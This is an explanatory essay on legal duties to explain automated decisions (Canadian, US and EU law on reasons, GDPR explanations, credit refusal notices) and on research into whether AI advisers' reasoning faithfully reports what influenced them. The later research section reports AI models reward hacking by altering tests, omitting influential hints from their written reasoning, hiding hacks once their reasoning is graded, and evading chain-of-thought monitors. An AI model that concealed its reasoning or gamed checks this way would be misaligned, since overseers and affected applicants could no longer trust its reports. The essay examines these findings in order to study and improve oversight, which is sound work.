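The approach in *Haghshenas* works well for some errors. If the spreadsheet leaves out an applicant's bank statement and the officer refuses because there is no evidence of savings, the court can find the mistake by comparing the reasons with the file, without anyone having to understand the software. A refusal from 2026 that cited invented job duties would be open to the same challenge. Under *Vavilov*, a court can set aside a decision based on a fundamental misreading of the evidence, and the applicant would not have to prove whether a machine or the officer had invented the duties.

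It works badly when the software affects whom officers examine closely. As in the hardship office, officers could then give a true and permitted ground for each refusal, and the unfairness would be visible only by comparing those refused with people whose files were not before the court. Process and substance are hard to separate in that situation, because the process determines whose weaknesses an officer looks for.

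Canadian applicants may also have less evidence than the American grant recipients had. The department has said that officers do not keep their working spreadsheets from Chinook, only the notes they transfer to the main system. In the humanities case, the spreadsheets were the plaintiffs' best evidence.

### Which standard each court enforced

| Ruling | What the court examined | What it enforced |
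|---|---|---|
| *Chenery* | The grounds the agency gave at the time | Adequacy |
| *State Farm* | The connection between the facts and the choice | Adequacy |
| *Morgan* | The published decision, not the official's thinking | Neither sincerity nor faithfulness |
| *Department of Commerce* | Whether the stated reason matched the evidence | Sincerity |
| *Loomis* | Whether other factors supported the sentence | Adequacy |
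| Humanities grants, December 2025 | Whether the record showed how officials had decided | The evidence needed to test sincerity |
| Humanities grants, May 2026 | The grounds officials acted on, and their authority | Permitted grounds and lawful authority |
| *Vavilov* and *Haghshenas* | The written reasons, read with the file | Adequacy |

None of these courts required an explanation to be faithful to the model. In most of the cases, this was because there was no model or nobody had explained it. But the judges in *Loomis* could have required some account of how COMPAS worked, and they instead required only warnings and independent reasons.

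The hardship letter would pass most of these tests. It gives a true and permitted ground, which the officer believed and stated at the time. The applicant's best argument under American law would be that the adviser's output belongs in the record because the officer considered it. If the score influenced the officer and depended on the district, then the office indirectly relied on a factor the law does not allow. *State Farm* supports that argument, but none of these rulings settles whether a court would extend it to a factor hidden inside a score.

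The argument is easier to make against an office that admits in its letters that it used the adviser, so offices have a reason not to mention it. Even if the court ordered the office to hand over what the officer had seen, the applicant's lawyer would find an explanation that listed only the missed appointments. That explanation would mislead the judge as it had misled the officer, unless someone reran the adviser without the district.

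## What European law and US credit law require an explanation to say

People in the European Union who have been scored by a computer can sometimes demand an explanation of how it did so, which the Wisconsin court did not give Eric Loomis. Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to tell applicants why they were refused credit. These rules come closer to requiring faithful explanations than the rules North American courts use to review officials, but they differ in who must explain and what the explanation must cover.

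### The duty of public bodies to give reasons

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires EU institutions to give reasons for their decisions. National authorities have duties under their own law, such as the Danish and German rules that require a truthful account. They must also follow the general principles of EU law when they apply EU rules.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, explained the purpose of giving reasons in *Heylens* (1987). Georges Heylens, a Belgian football trainer working in Lille, asked France to recognise his Belgian diploma. The ministry refused, citing the opinion of a committee that had given no reasons. The Court held that someone in his position must be able to find out the reasons for a refusal, so that they can decide with full knowledge of the facts whether it is worth going to court.

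A grants office that wrote only "our system assessed you as high risk" would repeat the ministry's mistake, with software in place of the committee. But the public body must give the affected person reasons only for the decision as a whole and need not explain each piece of advice it received. If the hardship officer based the decision on the missed appointments, a letter that cites them is probably enough, even if it doesn't mention the adviser.

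### When a score counts as the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is more specific about software and applies to companies as well as public bodies. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

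Under Article 15 of the GDPR, the person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require the organisation to supply the same information without being asked. The word "explanation" appears only in the preamble, which is not binding, so lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR gave anyone a right to an explanation.

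An organisation could apparently avoid these rules by having a person make the final decision, but *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023) made this harder. A German bank had turned down a loan applicant after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

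The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not get an explanation, because the agency would not have to provide one and the bank did not know how the agency had calculated the score. Górski writes that the Advocate General, who advises the Court, wanted explanations to cover both the weights the agency uses across all its decisions and the reasons for the individual result.

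The hardship office differs because it both runs the adviser and makes the decision. *SCHUFA* does not directly settle such a case, but guidelines from European privacy regulators say that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having someone routinely approve the output without any real influence on the result. The applicant's rights may therefore depend on how the officer works. The applicant can demand an explanation of the model if the officer routinely approves its recommendations, but may lose that right if the officer reads the file and weighs the score with everything else, even though the score could still have decided the outcome. The applicant cannot tell from the letter how the officer reached the decision.

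The European Commission has proposed changes to Article 22. A compromise text circulating among EU governments in March 2026 appeared to drop them, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

### A ten-euro phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer known as CK a contract that would have cost €10 a month. It refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet indicated that her finances were not good enough.

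CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to say more, and lost in October 2019. The agency had given CK a score and told her it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally, but the court found that this did not let her understand how it had arrived at the score. The agency still told her nothing more. The City Council of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough, so CK challenged that decision in court.

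The Vienna court appointed an expert, who said that CK needed at least four things:

- the personal data the agency had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the agency had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check its account. There was good reason to doubt that account, because the information CK had received showed very good credit standing, yet the profiling had treated her as not creditworthy enough for €10 a month. The Vienna court worried that if people could not check what they were told, organisations could give them false information. It asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

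In February 2025, the Court confirmed that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of an automated decision. Some translations of "meaningful information" suggest that the information must be useful or relevant, and others that it must be important or easy to understand. The Court decided that these meanings complement each other. An organisation must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, and a system's complexity does not excuse an organisation from explaining it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed her result.

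The words "actually applied" require faithfulness. If the agency had used a different procedure for the operator, its statement about equal weighting would not explain why CK was refused, however easy it was to understand. The Court said that the agency would then have to explain how it had obtained the actual result. The ruling also requires intelligibility, so the agency could not comply by sending CK only the formula from the expert's list.

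Suppose the grants office let the hardship adviser refuse people automatically. An explanation that named only the missed appointments would not meet this standard, because the Court said people must be able to understand which of their data the organisation used. A bare list of the four possible scores might be too cryptic. The office could explain the refusal faithfully and intelligibly in one sentence by saying that the adviser refuses people who have missed appointments and live in this district, but not people with only one of these factors.

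The same requirement limits what Bob can leave out of his explanation. On its own, the Court's suggestion about varying the data might let him tell Alice about her salary without mentioning that she would have got the loan if she were a man. But if his model used her sex, he would also have to tell her that. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, says people must be able to understand which of their data were used and how.

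The Court did not give CK a right to see other people's scores. If an organisation believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court found that an Austrian law that generally denied access when access would compromise a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR. Under this rule, the maker of COMPAS could not have kept its method from the authorities merely by calling it a trade secret.

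An authority with access to the model could rerun it with different data and find out whether an explanation is true. But this procedure for handing over secrets begins only when an organisation claims to have something to protect. If the organisation instead sends a plausible but false explanation, the person may have no reason to complain. CK became suspicious because her good score did not fit the refusal. If the agency had sent her a false list of weaknesses, she might have believed it. Authorities can demand information on their own initiative, but they cannot check every letter.

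If the agency truthfully said that it had marked CK down because of her address, other rules would determine whether this was allowed, including the GDPR's limits on sensitive data such as ethnicity and health. The explanation would at least allow CK to raise the point. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses an earlier argument by Edwards and Veale that even a correct attribution has little meaning for people who cannot use it to contest the decision. The Court similarly treats the right to contest a decision as the main purpose of explaining it.

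The Court of Justice ruled more than five years after CK had won in Austria, and then sent the case back to the court in Vienna to apply the ruling.

### The AI Act and decisions made by people

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act requires the "deployer", the organisation that uses an AI system, to explain certain decisions to the people they affect (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The duty applies when the deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision does not have to be solely automated, so the article can cover an officer who takes advice from software.

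Annex III includes systems that authorities use to assess eligibility for essential public benefits. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes that it also covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud. Under Article 86, an affected person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken", so the article concerns the whole decision as well as the model.

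The right has three exceptions. It does not cover systems in point 2 of Annex III, which deals with critical infrastructure such as road traffic and water supply. Other EU or national laws can restrict it. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so someone in CK's position would rely on the GDPR.

The wording allows an unhelpful answer. The hardship office might write, "The adviser gave you a risk score of 50. An officer then reviewed your application and refused it because you had missed appointments." This describes the adviser's role and gives a main element of the decision, but the applicant would not learn about the district.

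BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by a federation of European consumer organisations, argues for a stricter reading because Article 86 uses the word "meaningful", which the Court had already interpreted in CK's case, and because people need to recognise a violation of their rights before they can complain about it. This is a good argument, especially when the violation is discrimination that an officer's letter would not reveal. But Article 86 does not mention the "logic involved", the phrase the Court was interpreting, so judges might conclude that legislators meant to require less.

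BEUC also wants deployers to offer explanations without being asked, and to give reasons if they refuse to provide one. Official guidance may settle some of this. In June 2026, *A view from Brussels*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the Commission and Europe's privacy regulators were preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together.

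A deployer that bought its system may not know enough to explain it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes that developers supply a card that explains how the system reached an individual output and states that explanation's limitations. The deployer could use the card to write to the affected person. The officer would still have to add the grounds for the final decision, which the developer cannot know.

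Before the Act was amended, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gave the article's start date as 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most rules for high-risk systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national supervision were not ready, but it did not postpone Article 86. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, by the privacy think tank FPF, confirms that the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026.

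Article 86 therefore formally applies already, but the provision that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk has been postponed. An office could argue that no Annex III system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III and that legislators chose not to delay the article. Both readings are defensible, so applicants cannot count on the right to an explanation before December 2027.

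Some people will have to wait longer for the right to an explanation under Article 86. If a high-risk system was already in use when the postponed rules take effect, the Act generally covers its operators only after a significant change to its design. Operators of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Private lenders have no such deadline, so they could keep using an unchanged older model indefinitely without Article 86 applying.

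### Explaining a credit assessment

That lender would still have to comply with the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026. When a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, Article 18(8) gives the consumer the right to a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment from the lender, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also give their point of view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

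The word "involves" makes this right broader than the right in Article 22 of the GDPR, because a lender cannot avoid it by having a loan officer sign the refusal. The lender must also explain any score it buys from an agency, so it needs a contract that requires the agency to give it enough information to do so. CK could not have used this right, because an ordinary phone contract is not a loan.

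The explanation must cover the whole assessment as well as the software's part in it, which gives some support to Górski's view that borrowers are entitled to a legal justification. Although Article 18(8) does not repeat the Court's words "actually applied", a lender that gave a false account of the logic would not have explained it, and the borrower could make little use of the right to a review.

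### Refusal notices in the United States

In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must give its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, impose this duty whether or not a computer took part in the decision. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough.

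The reasons must also "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", a requirement repeated in a 2023 circular from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). In one of the circular's examples, an algorithm rejects an applicant because of their profession. If the lender wrote "insufficient projected income" instead, that might sound like a better reason for refusing a loan, but the lender would probably break the rules, even if it believed that profession mattered only because it affects future income.

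Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender may not leave out a principal factor merely because its connection with credit is unclear. For example, it must mention the age of the applicant's car if the score depended on it. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether the applicant had lived there for too short a time. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

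US credit law also has a rule for lenders who combine credit scores with human review. If the score alone leads to the refusal, the reasons must come from the factors in the score. If the applicant passes the scoring stage but a loan officer refuses them, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If the score is inconclusive and the officer refuses after further review, the reasons must come from both.

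A lender might use a model that works like the hardship adviser but counts missed loan payments instead of missed appointments. If the model automatically refused a borrower, the notice should name both missed payments and district, because they are the only two factors and the refusal depended on both. The borrower would learn that the district mattered, but not that it counted only against people who had missed payments. Under the European ruling, an explanation would also have to state that principle.

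The commentary accepts several methods for choosing the principal reasons. In one, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and reports the largest shortfalls. This works for a scorecard that adds up points. It is less suitable for a model in which one factor changes the effect of another, because neither factor has a fixed number of points. The lender has to choose how to divide the combined effect between the factors, and different choices can produce different lists of reasons.

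The CFPB said in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that these duties apply in full to opaque models, even if the lender doesn't understand its own model well enough to comply. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023) criticised the agency for its "overt suspicion" of AI. In May 2025, under the Trump administration, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents. According to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, these included a circular on refusal notices.

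Withdrawing guidance did not repeal the regulation. The law firm Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) suggested that lenders document how their policies comply with the law, and warned that states and private plaintiffs could still enforce it. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns refusal notices. Lenders must therefore still give specific and accurate reasons.

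One change does affect what borrowers can do with those reasons. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that the agency will no longer use disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. This approach uses statistics to find practices that disadvantage a group, even if nobody intended to discriminate. If most people in the district belonged to a racial minority, comparing borrowers inside and outside it could have exposed the disparity. A borrower may now receive an accurate notice that names the district and still have no claim under Regulation B without evidence of intent.

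### Where the misleading letter would fail

The table shows how each rule applies to an explanation that mentions only the missed appointments (or missed payments, for a lender) when the score also depended on the district.

| Rule | Who owes it to whom | What it must cover | Is this explanation enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duty to give reasons | Public body to affected person | The whole decision | Probably, if the officer acted on that ground |
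| GDPR Article 15 | Organisation responsible for the automated decision or score to the person scored | How the system reached its result | No |
| AI Act Article 86 | Deployer to affected person | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Unsettled |
| Consumer Credit Directive Article 18(8) | Lender to consumer | The credit assessment, including the automated part | Probably not |
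| US Regulation B | Lender to refused applicant | The principal reasons for refusal, including factors scored | No, if the district was a principal reason |

An American lender that copied this explanation into a refusal notice in good faith could still violate Regulation B. To comply, it needs an explanation it has some reason to believe is faithful.

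## Whether AI advisers can report what drove their advice

A lender that uses a scorecard can look up what drove a refusal. If the lender instead uses a language model that reads an applicant's whole file and writes a recommendation, researchers have to run experiments to find out what influenced the recommendation, and most of the results since 2025 are discouraging.

### Removing inputs

To test a feature attribution, researchers usually extend the removal test to the whole ranking. They delete the highest-ranked factor, rerun the model, and repeat with the next factor down the list. If the ranking is faithful, the model's score should change a lot at first and little at the end.

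If deleting a factor means setting it to "no", then deleting the missed appointments in the hardship case lowers the score by 40 points and deleting the district lowers it by 30, so an explanation that ranks missed appointments first looks more faithful. Researchers can also replace the factor with the value of a randomly chosen applicant and average the results, which may produce a different ranking.

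Suppose that 60% of applicants have missed appointments and 10% live in the district. Replacing the attendance record with a random applicant's leaves the score at 50 in 60% of cases and lowers it to 10 in the rest, for an average of 34. Replacing the address with a random applicant's leaves the score at 50 in 10% of cases and lowers it to 20 in the rest, for an average of 23.

| How the office deletes a factor | Drop without missed appointments | Drop without district | Larger factor |
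|---|---|---|---|
| Sets it to "no" | 40 | 30 | Missed appointments |
| Uses a random applicant's value | 16 | 27 | District |

The order of the Shapley values also reverses, from 25 and 15 to about 11 and 22. Neither method is wrong, but one compares this applicant with someone who kept every appointment and lives elsewhere, while the other uses the office's usual applicants. Most of those applicants have also missed appointments, so the address is what makes this applicant unusual.

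Researchers can't use a faithfulness test to settle which ranking is better, because the test also requires them to choose how to delete factors. A dishonest office could also use that choice to get the explanation it wants.

Deleting information from a text can also make the rest hard to understand. If someone deletes every mention of a hospital stay from an applicant's letter, the model's output might change because the remaining sentences make little sense, not because the hospital stay mattered.

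Both ways of deleting the district show that it changed the recommendation, so the officer does not need a ranking to learn this.

### Planting a hint

A language model has no fixed list of factors to delete, so researchers often add something instead:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours C.
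3. They pick out the questions on which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. They count how often the written reasoning mentions the hint's influence.

Models sometimes change their answers at random, so a careful test also measures how often this happens without a hint.

In an early version of this test, Turpin and colleagues arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always A (*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2023). They reviewed 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

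Reasoning models, which developers train to write at length before they answer, do better. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion and an answer hidden in a file's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, DeepSeek R1 mentioned it 39% of the time and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so the omissions weren't due to brevity. The study used exam questions and early 2025 models. But if an adviser mentioned an applicant's address as rarely as Claude mentioned hints, the officer would miss its influence in three out of four cases where it changed the advice.

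The rate of admission has a flaw as a measure, because a model that listed every fact in every file would score 100%. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, uses a better one. A second model, the monitor, reads the reasoning and judges whether the property in question, such as a hint's influence, was present. The score is

monitorability = true positive rate × true negative rate

If the monitor recognises 80% of the influenced answers and clears 90% of the others, the score is 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.25. Monitorability is a slightly weaker property than faithfulness, because the reasoning only has to contain enough clues for a reader to work out what happened.

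Some of these tests resemble an adviser's work more closely than exam questions do. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses one in which a model's memory contains information about a user that can influence its recommendations, and another in which a suggestion pushes the model towards a wrong moral judgement. An applicant's address could similarly affect a benefits recommendation.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates questions about influence (why a model gave an answer) from questions about process (what steps it took). Written reasoning can answer one without answering the other. For example, an adviser might have to write out an applicant's monthly income to add it up correctly. If it left out one payslip because of where the applicant lives, every line it wrote could still be accurate, and the officer could follow the arithmetic without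 learning why the total was wrong.

### Training the reasoning to look acceptable

During training, developers reward a model for doing well on tasks, and it may learn shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task properly. For example, a coding model might alter the tests its program is supposed to pass. Researchers call this reward hacking. Developers can often spot it because the model writes about the shortcut in its reasoning, so they may be tempted to penalise the model for mentioning shortcuts there.

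Google analysed an existing small training run, which was not part of any production model, to estimate what happens when training rewards depend on a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

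If the signs in the solutions are a good guide to the number of hacks, we can combine these figures. For every 100 hacks at the start of training, the numbers would be roughly:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

On this estimate, unmentioned hacks quadrupled while mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. Someone tracking the vocabulary would have thought the problem was disappearing when it was getting worse.

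In a comparable run, after Google hid the reasoning from the grader, hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that grading the reasoning caused the drop in such wording, but it doesn't show that grading caused the rise in hacking, which might have happened anyway.

A company could get a similar result by training an adviser on officers' ratings of its explanations. Suppose officers give low ratings to any reasoning that mentions the district, because they know it is not a permitted ground. The adviser can get better ratings by no longer using the district or by no longer mentioning it. If the company also rewards accurate predictions of misuse, and the district improves those predictions, the adviser gets the most reward by using the district without mentioning it. Every explanation would then cite missed appointments, and the company could believe it had removed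 the bias.

This is a strong argument against training explanations to be adequate when they are supposed to report how the model works. It doesn't count against requiring adequate reasons, because Google's run involved shortcuts on tasks rather than legal grounds, and it doesn't show that a reason officers approve of is false. The applicant, for example, did miss the appointments. The argument also doesn't affect Babic and colleagues' proposal, which does not rely on the model's account of itself.

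A company might try to avoid the problem by grading only the draft letter and not the reasoning. This is safer but may not be enough. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites earlier research suggesting that reasoning can become harder to monitor simply because the same model writes both the graded output and the reasoning. A model that learns to leave the district out of its letters might also leave it out of its reasoning.

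Some developers have accidentally graded their models' written reasoning during training. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that this happened with several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function while training Claude Mythos. The OpenAI result suggests that a small amount of accidental grading may do little harm. But a benefits office that buys a model cannot tell from the model's reasoning whether it was graded in training, so the office has to ask the developer.

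Reasoning can become unfaithful even when nobody grades it. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared two training runs in which models learned to exploit flaws in a coding environment despite instructions not to. The reasoning was unfaithful only in the run that used a KL penalty, a common setting that discourages a model from drifting far from its earlier behaviour. A possible explanation is that the earlier model rarely wrote about cheating, so the penalty kept cheating out of its reasoning while its solutions changed. With only two runs, though, the difference could have another cause.

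### Reasoning without writing

A language model doesn't have to write down everything it works out. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied two abilities that could make written reasoning less informative. One is solving problems without writing any reasoning. The other is controlling what the reasoning contains, which researchers test with instructions such as "avoid this word".

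Wang and colleagues found that models get better at unwritten reasoning as their perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and developers try to reduce it because better prediction generally makes a model more capable. Some changes to a model's architecture also improve unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text written by other models can both increase a model's control over its written reasoning. Wang and colleagues call these two abilities imperfect proxies for how well a model can be monitored, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

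*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that in AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The best earlier model tested managed only six-minute problems. OpenAI also found in its own tests that Astra's reasoning was less monitorable than that of earlier models, according to a passage from its system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at AISI report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

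Written reasoning is more likely to be informative when a task is too difficult to do without it. Most benefit decisions require little written reasoning, so this matters less for them. The hardship adviser's rule, for example, has two factors and three possible scores. Even an older language model could apply it without writing anything down, so the adviser's reasoning could leave out the district without making the task harder.

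Evidence about the second ability is more mixed. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported a test of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks, each with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. The frontier models followed the instruction between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Their reasoning often mentioned that they were breaking it, but they continued to do so. In one small open model, more reinforcement learning made control more than ten times worse. Wang and colleagues later found that reinforcement learning can improve control, so its effect seems to depend on the model and the training.

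Offices also can't assume a model has been tested for this. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has very strong control over its reasoning, but nobody knew this at its release because the test did not exist yet. A model that can keep a word out of its reasoning when told to won't necessarily hide an applicant's address without being asked. In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, the relationship between control and monitorability across 12 models depended on which instruction and which test the researchers used.

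### Better results

Written reasoning can still be very useful to someone who reads a lot of it. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* used GPT-4o, an older model, to look for reward hacking by a more advanced one. GPT-4o did much better when it could read the other model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions and outputs.

The same could be true in the grants office. Suppose the address changes the adviser's recommendation in 20 files, and the reasoning has a 25% chance of mentioning the address in each. The chance that none of the 20 mentions it is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. An auditor who reads all 20 will almost certainly find a mention, but an officer who reads only one will probably not. This calculation assumes that the omissions are independent. If training has taught the adviser never to mention addresses, reading more files will not help. A mention of the address is therefore a good reason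 to investigate, but the lack of one does not show that the address had no effect.

Training might also make reasoning more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its own output. Because no monitor judges the reasoning, the method doesn't pressure the model to look innocent. Bakker and Anwar tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor in different ways, including one that had learned to evade a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. In models whose reasoning had not become harder to monitor, the method made unsafe responses easier to predict.

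An explanation can help people predict an AI adviser's recommendations accurately without reporting what caused them. Suppose an adviser wrote "serious record of missed appointments" whenever it recommended refusal and "minor record" whenever it didn't. An officer could predict every recommendation from those words. But if the adviser called a record serious only when the applicant lived in a particular district, the officer wouldn't learn from the explanation that the address had affected the recommendation. To catch this, the office would need to change the address and check whether the description of the record also changed.

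The best evidence that advisers can meet a faithfulness standard comes from models that don't need a separate explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin presents a short list of rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested again within two years. The rules predict an arrest for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
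- anyone with more than three prior offences

The rules predict no arrest for everyone else. On records from Florida, they were about as accurate as COMPAS, the secret program that rated Eric Loomis. A defendant could read the rules in a minute and see which one applied to him. He could also see that the rule for the youngest group applies only to men, and object to it.

Readable rules can still be unfair, and Rudin's example doesn't show that a short list of rules would work as well as an opaque model for reading X-rays or long witness statements. But for predictions from a few facts about a person, an office should check whether a readable model does as well before choosing an opaque one.

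### Which advisers can meet the standard now

| Kind of adviser | What the office can find out | Can it meet a faithfulness standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard or short list of rules | How each factor affected the advice | Yes |
| Statistical model with many inputs, which the office can rerun | Whether changing a particular factor and its stand-ins changes the advice | Yes, for that question, but not for a single ranking of all factors |
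| Language model that reads the file and recommends a decision | Whether a planted or deleted fact changes the advice, and how often the reasoning mentions it | Not through its written reasoning alone |
| Score from a supplier that allows neither inspection nor reruns | Only what the supplier discloses | No |

An office that needs a language model to read long files could have the model extract the facts, such as "missed appointments on 3 and 17 March", and use a published rule to turn them into a recommendation. The officer could then explain exactly how the rule produced the recommendation and check both dates against the file. The model could still introduce bias when extracting facts, for instance by accepting excuses for missed appointments less readily when the applicant lives in the district. To detect this, the office would have to give the model the same file with a different address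 and compare the extracted facts.

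## Whether explanations improve decisions and the reasons people give

An officer can check two missed appointments against the file and catch a wrong date without knowing how the adviser found it. Some researchers think such checks are the main way explanations help people decide, and that they can matter more than faithfulness. Experiments partly support this view, but most measure whether people get the right answer, and the officer also needs reasons to put in a letter.

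### Four outcomes

Suppose the hardship office tries out a new kind of explanation and wants to know whether it works. It could measure:

- accuracy, or how often officers who use the adviser make the right decision
- reliance, or how often they follow the adviser when it is right and when it is wrong
- confidence or satisfaction, or how sure they feel and how useful they find the explanation
- the quality of their reasons, or whether their letters would satisfy the applicant, a senior official or a court

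An explanation can improve one of these without improving the others. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations always let them tell when it is right, so both rely on it perfectly. Yet Avery's final accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%, and Blake's is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%.

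Reliance also differs from trust. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* defines trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to someone, and reliance as acting on their advice. It cites evidence that people may accept advice despite having reservations about the system. Officers who say in a survey that they distrust the adviser may therefore still be following it.

Many studies call reliance appropriate when people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Fok and Weld object that nobody can apply this standard until the result is known. Suppose a lender receives two identical loan applications with the same advice on both, and one borrower repays while the other defaults. By this standard, the lender should have followed the advice once and rejected it once, despite having no way to tell the cases apart when deciding. Fok and Weld would instead judge reliance by whether people follow the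 AI when they have reason to expect it to do better than they would. This is also fairer to officials, who have to justify a decision by what they knew when they made it.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld's main example is an AI that determines whether there is a way through a maze. If it outputs only "yes", a person who has not solved the maze can only believe or ignore the answer. If it also draws the path, the person can trace it in seconds, accept the answer if the path works, and solve the maze themselves if it doesn't. The person and the AI can then do better together than either would alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person. Fok and Weld argue that explanations produce this benefit only to the extent that they let people check the answer.

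Most explanations don't help people verify the AI's answer. In another of their examples, an AI wrongly classifies a hostile film review as positive and highlights the sentences that praise the special effects. Those sentences are positive, but the reader has to read the rest of the review to discover that the reviewer thought the film was terrible. Highlighting works much better for a question such as where Einstein was born, because one sentence from a trusted source answers it.

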